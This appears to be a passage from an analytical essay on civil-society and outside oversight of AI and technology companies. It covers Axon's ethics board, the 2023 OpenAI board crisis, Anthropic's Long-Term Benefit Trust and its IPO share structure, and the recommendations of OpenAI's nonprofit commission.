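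By January 2023, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to build support for armed drones, according to Friedman and colleagues. Later that year, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) described the halt as temporary and reported that Axon had bought a company that made military drones. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones, though it doesn't prove that Axon had revived the school project.

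The resignations achieved what a year of advice had not, largely because they were public. Axon could override the board's vote before the members had published their reasoning, but it could not stop reporters from asking why three-quarters of its ethics board had left. The members' non-disclosure agreements let them discuss what Axon had already made public, so Smith's announcement freed them to explain their objections. If Axon had continued with the drone in secret, they could have said much less.

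A member can resign in protest only once. Axon's board disbanded soon after the resignations, and its former members lost their early view of the company's plans. The threat to resign is therefore most useful while the company still wants the board and believes its members might leave. It also requires members to have a continuing role, which OpenAI's commissioners did not have once they had reported.

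### Face recognition returns

On 2 December 2025 Axon (2025) announced a limited test of face recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, which it called early-stage research and not a product launch. The cameras compared faces with a watch list of "high-risk offenders" when officers were recording, and trained officers reviewed possible matches, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Another company, Corsight AI, supplied the matching software.

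Smith's 2019 promise covered commercial products "at this time", so a research trial more than six years later did not break it. The board had gone further, advising Axon not to develop face-matching products until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups. Even then, it wanted genuine public debate before any jurisdiction adopted the technology.

Edmonton's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, but Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that her office had not approved it. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need permission. Friedman, by then an outside critic, told the Associated Press in an article carried by the Daily Herald that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. As of April 2026, Edmonton's police were expected to report on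 the trial before taking any further action.

The 2019 advice may have helped delay face recognition on Axon's cameras for several years, which could matter a great deal to people the software would have misidentified. But the board that had obtained Axon's promise no longer existed when the company changed course, so it could not hold Axon to that promise.

### Advice on designing a board

The Axon board produced some of the early advice on how such bodies should work. In 2019 it called ethics boards "very much an experiment" and recommended that companies consult them before designing a product, when changes are still easy to make. It also warned against one-off consultation, because members need time to absorb information, ask further questions and see what the company does next. Because no board can examine every product, it wanted engineers to use checklists based on the board's ethical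 framework.

Axon had consulted the members about the drone project for more than a year, so they had a detailed position ready when it made its announcement, and their objections were hard to dismiss as a hasty reaction. But Axon still ignored the result of the consultation. Similarly, DeepMind's reviewers had excellent access, which helped them ask better questions but gave them no power over the company's decisions.

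Google and Axon each chose their board's initial members, then met opposition from people who felt excluded or disliked the choices. Axon's board partly remedied this by suggesting and ratifying later members itself. This made the board less dependent on the company's choices, although some members worried that it would become self-perpetuating. Unlike the workers in Germany and Finland, the communities affected by Axon's products still had no right to choose any members.

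Smith opposed letting the board veto products. In remarks quoted in *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, he argued that if the board had governing rights, Axon would need to appoint more members with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the purpose of seeking outside criticism. A company does have good reason to choose members who are less likely to object when they can block its products. But this problem arises only if the company controls the appointments. Axon could have avoided it by giving the veto to people it could neither choose nor remove, though few companies would volunteer to do that.

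## 2023 to 2026: seats that can elect or remove company leaders

Axon's ethics board could embarrass the company's chief executive, but it had no say in whether he kept his job. Outsiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have had such a say. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within five days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has given the power to choose most of its directors to a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company.

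### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studies the security risks of AI at a Georgetown University research centre. Of the six, Toner most clearly held a civil-society seat.

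Because the nonprofit controlled the business, a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of employees or investors, including Microsoft, the largest. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit the company.

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Toner later offered a fuller explanation in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, from the Swiss broadcaster SRF. She said that the directors had not been getting the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and had concluded they could no longer trust Altman. She also said that she had learned from Twitter about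 ChatGPT's release, which came a year before the dismissal.

Before the directors dismissed Altman, Sutskever assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI, according to *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Mowshowitz's AI newsletter that discusses a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told the reporters that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this but did not deny it.

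OpenAI gave its account in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for the new board. The company said the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not concern about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also said the old board had been entitled to dismiss him, but his conduct had not required it. In both accounts the directors had lost trust in Altman, and the accounts differ mainly on how serious this was. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than OpenAI's account suggests, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about safety problems.

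### Five days in November

Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and said he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. The board went through more than one interim chief executive before settling on Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Altman a job leading an AI team there.

On Monday 20 November, 505 employees, more than 70% of the staff, published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* reported that they wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to be reinstated. Sutskever signed the letter and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion,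 and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Altman returned under an agreement reached by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The outgoing directors had some leverage because only they could legally appoint their successors. They did not give Altman control of the board, and he regained his seat only in March 2024.

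### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors had the power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop employees from leaving. Much of the company's value lay in its researchers, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If the board had refused to reinstate Sam Altman, it might have kept control of OpenAI but lost most of the staff. Investors had no votes, but this mattered little because Microsoft's job offers were a more effective threat to the board than votes would have been.

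The board also asked employees to accept Altman's dismissal without telling them what he had done, which left others to supply a reason. CNN reported that the dismissal followed a dispute over the direction of research, which the company's leaders denied. Sutskever's evidence was not ready to publish. He had sent it to his fellow directors as disappearing messages because, according to Mowshowitz, he feared Altman. When Sutskever changed sides, the outside directors lost the colleague best placed to explain the decision to the staff.

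A proper explanation might not have saved the board, since employees would still have had Microsoft's offer to fall back on and a share sale to protect. But it would have given undecided employees a reason to wait before signing the letter. The outsiders also had no base of support among staff, unlike German worker directors, who are elected by employees.

### How Anthropic's trust gets its votes

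Anthropic's founders began planning for outside control before the crisis at OpenAI. In 2021 they wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into investment documents, and the company introduced the Trust in 2023. Because directors answer to stockholders, Anthropic wanted to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that cared about more than profit.

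Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, that only its Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. The stock carries almost no claim on Anthropic's money, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the original schedule. The trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. It would have a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Morley, Berger and Simmerman are lawyers who helped to design the trust, so their essay is a reliable guide to the rules but not an independent assessment of them.

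Anthropic argued that young companies work best when few people need to agree, and that a gradual handover would allow time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. The board has since grown to seven members. The trust elects four of them, a majority it gained in April 2026.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's authority is to decide who sits on the board. The trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this does not give the trust a right to block them.

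Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks rather than intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they would make sure managers had reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic dangers instead of racing to release them first.

Trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This right gives trustees a stronger formal position than advisers usually have, and it addresses Toner's complaint about OpenAI. But it is of little use when trustees don't know there is something to ask about, such as an unannounced product.

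The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected that aim. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust's terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough. These are odd enforcers for a trust meant to protect the public from commercial pressure. OpenAI's charity, by comparison, answers to two state attorneys general.

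### How stockholders can change the rules

The 2023 terms allowed three ways of making important changes to the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

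Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" because such experiments are rarely right on the first try. This caution is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise become impossible to correct. But the same route could let investors remove a check on the company just when it became expensive. Anthropic's answer was to require very broad agreement among stockholders, with a supermajority that was to grow as the trust gained power.

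Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch" when covering a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI. The paper described the power as the key difference between the two companies' structures and favored Anthropic's, but it did not describe the conflict between mission and investors as solved.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so trustees need the support of their fellow trustees each year to stay on.

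| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 |
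| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization | 2023 to 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
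| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | Since October 2026 |

The trust has often had fewer than its intended five members. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Bahl and Robinson finished their terms when Cuéllar arrived. That left only three trustees until Bernanke joined in July, including when the trust gained the power to choose most of the board. One seat was still empty even after Stubbs's appointment, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

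The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Christiano, the founding trustee most closely associated with technical AI safety, left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees in October 2026 had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the trust as looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

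The trustees' lack of technical expertise is only partly a weakness, because they mostly choose directors. For that job, Bernanke's experience of leading an institution through a financial crisis may be more useful than the ability to train a model. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field." Technical expertise would matter more if managers and outside researchers disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, and the trustees had to decide whether their directors were handling the disagreement well.

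Most of the trustees have come from charities, think tanks and universities, so they hold civil-society seats in the broad sense. But no union, consumer group or community organization has a right to choose a trustee.

Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Trustees own no equity in Anthropic, which removes one reason to favour the company, but the prospect of a senior job there could give them another. Although nothing in the move shows that this prospect affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee, a waiting period before trustees could take jobs at the company would make their independence more credible.

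### What the trust has done with its votes

The trust's most visible decisions are its choices of directors. It elected Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. It also appears to have chosen Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who joined the board in February 2026. Its choice of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026 gave trust-appointed directors a majority of the board. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

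These directors come mainly from business, but they won't necessarily put profit first. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving that products are safe before selling them. Shah said the trust chose Hastings partly for his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*.

Under the four-part test, however, electing a director is weak evidence of constraint unless the company wanted someone else. Daniela Amodei publicly called Hastings "an ideal addition to our board", but that doesn't show whether the trust chose someone managers would have picked anyway or persuaded them in private.

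The trustees also advise the board and managers in private, which makes it hard to judge their part in the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company says it will have in place as its models become more dangerous. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Earlier versions required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. This let the trustees object to the rewrite but not block it, and they did not yet have a majority on the board.

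### Going public

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before offering shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

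The new investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but they cannot vote out the trust's four directors. A separate Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The founders hold this share through a company where each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Strategic partners hold a third class and generally cannot vote, while employees other than the founders hold a fourth and can vote on a few issues.

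Critics cited by Kahn objected that this would leave public shareholders little say over the company's direction. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). But the trust's protection from ordinary investors is an advantage for anyone who wants it to resist commercial pressure.

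The greater threat to the trust's independence may now come from inside the company. Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, they could do by vote what Altman's supporters at OpenAI did in 2023 by threatening to leave. They might have good reason to overrule the trustees if the trustees acted foolishly, but the founders include the managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

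If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, ending the founders' advantage (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The trust would then be far more powerful. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make hostile takeovers harder.

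The trust was intended to make Anthropic's board more independent, but it has also exempted the company from Nasdaq's usual requirement that independent directors handle board nominations. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and the requirement does not apply. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on its nominating committee.

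The trust's directors will also face financial pressure, even though shareholders can't remove them. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owed $69.8 billion of this within 12 months and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. A long delay to a profitable model would make those bills harder to pay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, so if the board dismissed a popular chief executive and the share price fell, many of them would immediately get less for any shares they sold.

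Anthropic has told investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that the money from the offering strengthened this resolve, and it does give the company more room to absorb a delay. If he broke the promise, the four directors elected by the trust would have enough votes to replace him, but they would need to explain the decision well enough to keep Anthropic's researchers from leaving.

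## April to July 2025: OpenAI's nonprofit commission, its members and its report

The five members of OpenAI's nonprofit commission could not elect or remove directors, as Anthropic's trustees can. OpenAI wanted their advice only on how a charity should spend its money. They also commented on who should control an AI company, though less firmly than press coverage suggested.

### Why OpenAI wanted a commission

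In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering a new structure, in which the business's success would fund a stronger nonprofit. Not For Private Gain later described the proposal as a typical public benefit corporation alongside an entirely separate nonprofit, whose philanthropic work would have no explicit connection to AI safety. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake in the business but lost control of it.

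OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the change quickly. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it had not converted by the end of 2025. An earlier $6.6 billion investment had a similar condition, with a deadline of October 2026. The attorneys general had no deadline, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Lovely that nobody could hurry them.

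Since January, a coalition of Californian nonprofits had been urging Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to investigate OpenAI. On 9 April, more than 50 organizations petitioned him to halt the company's conversion, which they said put up to $300 billion of charitable assets at risk (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). OpenAI had announced the commission a week before the petition and named its members six days after it.

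In its first announcement, OpenAI (2025) said the commission would help its philanthropy understand the most urgent and intractable problems that nonprofits face. It planned to build "the best-equipped nonprofit the world has ever seen", which would offer other charities AI technology as well as money. OpenAI had good practical reason to seek advice from people who had run big foundations. Its nonprofit had reported only $23 million in assets for 2023, as an Associated Press article in Newsday pointed out, and was about to become a large shareholder in a company valued at $300 billion.

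But advice on giving money away could not settle the legal dispute. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control of the business, and that the commission did nothing to answer it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem with a new nonprofit advisory* made the same criticism. Chan Loui thought the commission confirmed that OpenAI wanted "a typical corporate foundation". She said such a foundation could do a lot of good but would abandon the nonprofit's original purpose, or at least stretch it badly.

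Another former employee asked Lovely to imagine that in 1943 a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology benefit humanity held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, and to say what price it should sell for. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, could not think of any amount of money that would help OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than control of a leading AI company did. If he was right, even excellent advice on grants could not have made up for losing that control.

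The same former employee called OpenAI's emphasis on California "pandering" and said it felt like a bribe to the state's nonprofit sector. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity and a leader of the petitioning coalition, praised the commission's members but called the commission "a calculated distraction" in a statement reported by the Associated Press and Newsday. He told Obsolete that the commission reminded him of 2008, when banks that had helped crash the economy offered to teach everyone else financial literacy.

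OpenAI announced the commission before the petition, so the petition cannot have prompted it, though the coalition's earlier campaign might have. OpenAI's later conduct gives the critics better support. On 15 May its lawyers sent Bonta a thirteen-page letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They listed all five members, with biographies that emphasized their work in California, as part of their argument that the restructuring would advance the charity's mission. OpenAI (2025) had announced ten days earlier that it was dropping its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still needed Bonta's approval. Whatever its original motive for creating the commission, it was now using the members' reputations to persuade him.

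### The five members

Dolores Huerta, who had just turned 95, was the commission's only union leader. She co-founded the United Farm Workers with Cesar Chavez in 1962, later set up a foundation that trains community organizers in California, and holds the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Her natural constituency was farmworkers and poorer Californian communities, but OpenAI, rather than her union or any other, chose her for the role.

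Monica Lozano ran ImpreMedia, a Spanish-language media company, and edited *La Opinión*, the Los Angeles newspaper her grandfather founded. She then led the College Futures Foundation, which works to get more low-income students into college. She had also chaired California's State Board of Education and the regents who govern the University of California. Fortune identified her as a director of Apple, which had built ChatGPT into its Siri assistant the year before. OpenAI did not name Apple in either of its descriptions of her. In its April announcement, OpenAI wrote that she served on the boards of "important for-profit companies", and its lawyers told Bonta that she sat on the board of "a Fortune 50 technology company". The Apple seat was relevant to judging her independence, though it doesn't show that she favoured OpenAI.

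Robert Ross, a doctor, led The California Endowment for more than two decades and retired shortly before his appointment. The endowment is one of the two foundations created from the Blue Cross conversion. The petitioners had cited the health-care conversions of the 1990s as a precedent for OpenAI. OpenAI rejected the comparison in the same letter that presented Ross as one of its advisers. It argued that its nonprofit was not converting and that the earlier cases relied on statutes specific to health care.

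Jack Oliver was the member with the weakest ties to California. A lawyer and longtime Republican fundraiser, he was a managing partner of the investment firm Finback Partners and had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, Bono's organization against poverty and disease. He also led the public policy and government affairs team at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP). BCLP (2025) advertised his appointment as evidence of the depth of its AI practice, which advises clients on regulation, so his seat was useful to the firm whether or not OpenAI paid him.

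Daniel Zingale, the convener, had advised three California governors, including the Republican Arnold Schwarzenegger and the Democrat Gavin Newsom. He had run the state's Department of Managed Health Care, served on its Agricultural Labor Relations Board and been a senior vice president at Ross's foundation. When OpenAI appointed him, he was also a part-time adviser to the lobbying firm Sacramento Advocates. Awesome Capital's *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025) relays a Politico investigation that described Zingale's community meetings as part of OpenAI's political campaign in California, while noting that he was not an official employee. This third-hand account has an obvious slant and is poor evidence of what Zingale intended, though his contacts in Sacramento are not in dispute.

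The members knew a great deal about foundations, community organizing, education and state government but, according to Obsolete, had no clear experience in AI governance. That mattered little for a body meant to advise on grants, but it would have been a serious weakness if OpenAI had asked them to judge whether its models were safe. Two of the five came from the same foundation, which slightly narrowed their range of philanthropic experience.

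OpenAI did not mention pay in either of its April announcements. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, had published its members' fees, so outsiders could judge whether the money was large enough to matter.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI asked the advisers to examine how the nonprofit's philanthropy could address long-term problems, considering both the promise and the risks of AI. They were to advise the board on how to consult communities openly, including "everyday people" as well as charity leaders, and to collect ideas from people working in health, science, education and public services. They had 90 days to submit their findings to the board.

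The mandate gave the commission no vote, no grant budget and no defined role after it delivered its findings. OpenAI promised only that its board would "consider" the commission's insights as it developed the nonprofit, well before the end of 2025. OpenAI called the findings a milestone in an "ongoing" process of feedback, which left room for further work, but the Associated Press described the group as temporary.

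In April, OpenAI said the commission would "inform" its philanthropic efforts. Its May letter to Attorney General Bonta used stronger language, saying the commission's purpose was to "guide the Nonprofit's charitable activities", although the members had gained no new powers in between. If Bonta had read only the letter, he could have concluded that the commission had authority to direct the charity's work.

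### Three months of consultation

The commission delivered its report on 16 July, 92 days after OpenAI named the members. In the covering letter, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) told the board it had engaged with more than 500 people and 100 organizations, including unions, churches, clinics and youth groups. It invited written submissions, held seven community listening sessions and talked individually with acquaintances and colleagues. Calvin Kia Abbasi, the principal writer, and Serena Kirk, who handled community outreach, assisted the members.

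The commissioners added that the organizations represented over 7 million Americans. This figure is the organizations' reach, not the number of people whose views the commission heard. The commissioners sought out groups that knew particular communities, which is a sensible way to find ideas but a poor way to measure what Californians in general thought of them.

Some participants on the published list had close links to the commissioners or to OpenAI. They include the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers, The California Endowment, the College Futures Foundation and the Hidden Genius Project, a technology training programme for young people of colour that OpenAI's lawyers had described to Bonta as a partner. The commission also heard from LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, two leading members of the coalition against the restructuring, and OpenAI's lawyers wrote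 that it had contacted all the petitioners. The list also includes AI safety organizations such as the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project.

OpenAI gave the commissioners what they called "unfettered access" to its most senior AI researchers. Zingale said they decided early on to have no contact with Sam Altman, to protect their independence. They did quote him twice in the report. The commissioners stressed that they had initiated every meeting themselves.

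The commissioners took a reasonable precaution in avoiding the chief executive, but the researchers they spoke to also worked for the company. They praised the researchers' humility and told the board they trusted that OpenAI's commitment to its mission "runs deep". They did not describe what the researchers had told them about the dangers of the technology, so readers cannot tell whether they based this trust on evidence about safety or on good conversations.

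The commissioners acknowledged that some of the communities they visited were sceptical of the commission's own process, because researchers and institutions had long taken information from communities and included them only symbolically. Participants in the meetings and written submissions also worried that companies often consult the public after they have already decided. The commissioners called this scepticism "a critical form of accountability", but did not record who had raised it, how common it was or whether they had changed anything in response.

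### The ten recommendations

The report, *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, contains ten recommendations in three groups.

| Group | Recommendation | What OpenAI or its nonprofit would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor the mission | 1. A people-first charter | Adopt a binding statement of mission and values that covers grants, staffing and the design of platforms |
| | 2. Investment and ownership | Invest in line with the mission, and value fairly the assets that the nonprofit receives or governs |
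| | 3. Independence and legal accountability | Keep the board loyal to the public mission, guarantee funding from the business and affirm oversight by the attorneys general |
| Invest in the "people sector" | 4. Systems of everyday life | Fund local organizing, worker power, health care, education, housing and public infrastructure |
| | 5. An emergency fund | Quickly support community organizations that have lost their funding |
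| | 6. Democratic fluency | Help people understand and question AI through schools, libraries and congregations |
| | 7. A new kind of philanthropy | Make long-term grants, keep humans in charge and limit the terms of grant-making staff |
| Operate as a civic platform | 8. A mixed operating model | Combine grants to trusted groups with open competitions and investments |
| | 9. Rapid response | Keep money and staff ready for events such as a disinformation campaign |
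| | 10. Community accountability | Formalize public feedback, record what it changes and build in ways to dissent |

The commissioners used "people sector" to mean the organizations and relationships through which people take part in public life, such as unions, religious groups and community networks. They argued that AI was arriving at a time of economic division and low trust in institutions, and would make both worse unless these organizations were strong enough to influence how companies and governments used it. They wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to fund the organizations themselves over several years, whereas charities usually fund particular projects.

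The emergency fund was the commissioners' most urgent request. They wrote that youth organizing, local media, housing work and partnerships with unions had all lost philanthropic support in the previous year. The fund was meant to keep groups doing this work running while the nonprofit developed its longer-term plans, and to avoid the slow application cycles that often make grants arrive too late. But the commissioners asked only for "a substantial demonstrated commitment" and gave no figure, so OpenAI could have announced almost any sum and claimed to have met the recommendation.

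The commissioners had heard that grant applicants often copy a funder's language and preferred measures to win money, which discourages them from trying anything new. They therefore wanted the nonprofit to trust grantees from the outset, work out with them how to judge the results, and reward cooperation between groups that would otherwise compete. They also wanted staff who allocated grants to spend part of their time working in community organizations, and to leave their grant-making jobs after a fixed period so that nobody became a permanent gatekeeper.

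They also recommended that the nonprofit's executive leaders remain human. Zingale told the Associated Press that this was a serious recommendation and "a sign of the times". It is also among the easiest recommendations to check. Huerta's influence shows in the advice on the arts. She had told the other commissioners that community music and theatre could help heal fear and division, and the report recommends money for art cooperatives, local museums and regional cultural centres.

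The commission offered other suggestions as examples, not formal recommendations. The nonprofit could pay an "AI dividend" to people in a tribal or rural area where automation had displaced workers, or support trusts through which residents governed the use of their own data. It could help tenants anticipate an eviction and find legal aid. These ideas are more concrete than most of the ten recommendations, but because they were only examples, OpenAI could ignore them all without rejecting the commission's advice.

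The commissioners also proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would help charities use AI. This fitted OpenAI's own plans. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had written in April that the philanthropy would give nonprofits AI tools and reduce their spending on overheads and staff. Fortune raised the possibility that those nonprofits might then buy OpenAI's products. A corps of volunteers could help a small clinic with no programmers, but it could also win customers for the company, and the commissioners did not propose a rule to separate the charitable work from sales.

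### Beyond philanthropy

OpenAI had asked about the charity's giving, but the commissioners also commented on how the charity should be governed. Section 6 of the report starts from the claim that AI is too consequential for any single sector, including the private sector, to govern alone. The commissioners called the nonprofit's accountability to the attorneys general of California and Delaware a public asset and wanted it to continue after the review of the restructuring.

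They set out three structural principles:

- **Independence:** The nonprofit's directors must give their highest loyalty to its public mission and make all decisions in line with it.
- **Funding:** The nonprofit should have enough money to run its own programmes permanently.
- **Legal accountability:** The nonprofit should treat oversight by the attorneys general as a strength.

To make these principles work, the commission recommended strong conflict-of-interest rules and regular public reports with evidence of whether the nonprofit was achieving its mission. It also wanted the public to be able to see how community feedback affected the nonprofit's behaviour. It called for insulating the nonprofit from "for-profit interference" and putting humanity ahead of speed and valuation.

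The second recommendation, on valuing the nonprofit's assets, also went beyond the commission's mandate. The price of those assets was one of the main issues between OpenAI and the petitioners, who wanted Bonta to have them properly valued. OpenAI's lawyers had answered that this demand assumed a change of control that was not going to happen. In July the commissioners told the board that public trust depended on a fair valuation and transparent accounting, especially because so much of AI's value came from people's data, labour and culture. They agreed with the company's critics that the assets should be fairly valued, but did not say who should do it.

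If OpenAI built a social media service or tools for creators, the commission's members wanted it to promote accurate information, explain how it selected and amplified content, and protect users' right to dissent. On safety, they recommended that the nonprofit fund independent research, pay civil-society groups to "red-team" AI systems (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), and resist commercial pressure to play down harm. They did not propose letting anyone outside OpenAI delay a product, even one that performed badly in such tests.

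The commissioners deserve some credit for raising valuation and legal oversight, which a company that wanted only a list of good causes would have preferred them to leave alone. The Decoder had complained in April that the commission did not address who controlled OpenAI's most advanced systems. By July the commissioners had at least tried to address this, although their advice on control was much less specific than their advice on grants.

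### Whether the commission asked for nonprofit control

The commissioners never wrote that OpenAI should remain under a nonprofit's control, though the Associated Press summarized their report as a call for this. The summary fairly reflects the report's spirit and what Zingale said in an interview for the article. The commissioners referred repeatedly to the nonprofit "that oversees OpenAI", and their argument against private government of AI would make little sense if the nonprofit became an ordinary grant-maker. But they didn't say that it should keep the power to choose the business's directors or approve its major decisions. Where they mentioned moving "the locus of control", they were discussing philanthropy.

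One likely reason is that OpenAI had already promised in May to keep the nonprofit in control, so the commissioners may have considered the matter settled. But a promise of control can mean many things. OpenAI's lawyers had been more specific than the commissioners, telling Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors of the business, could remove them at any time and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. The commissioners neither endorsed those powers nor asked for stronger ones.

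Their definition of independence had a similar gap. They asked the nonprofit's directors to be loyal to the mission, but did not ask for any directors who had no seat on the board of the business. Two boards with identical members could satisfy the wording if the directors said they put the mission first, and outsiders would find that claim much harder to check than a list of directors.

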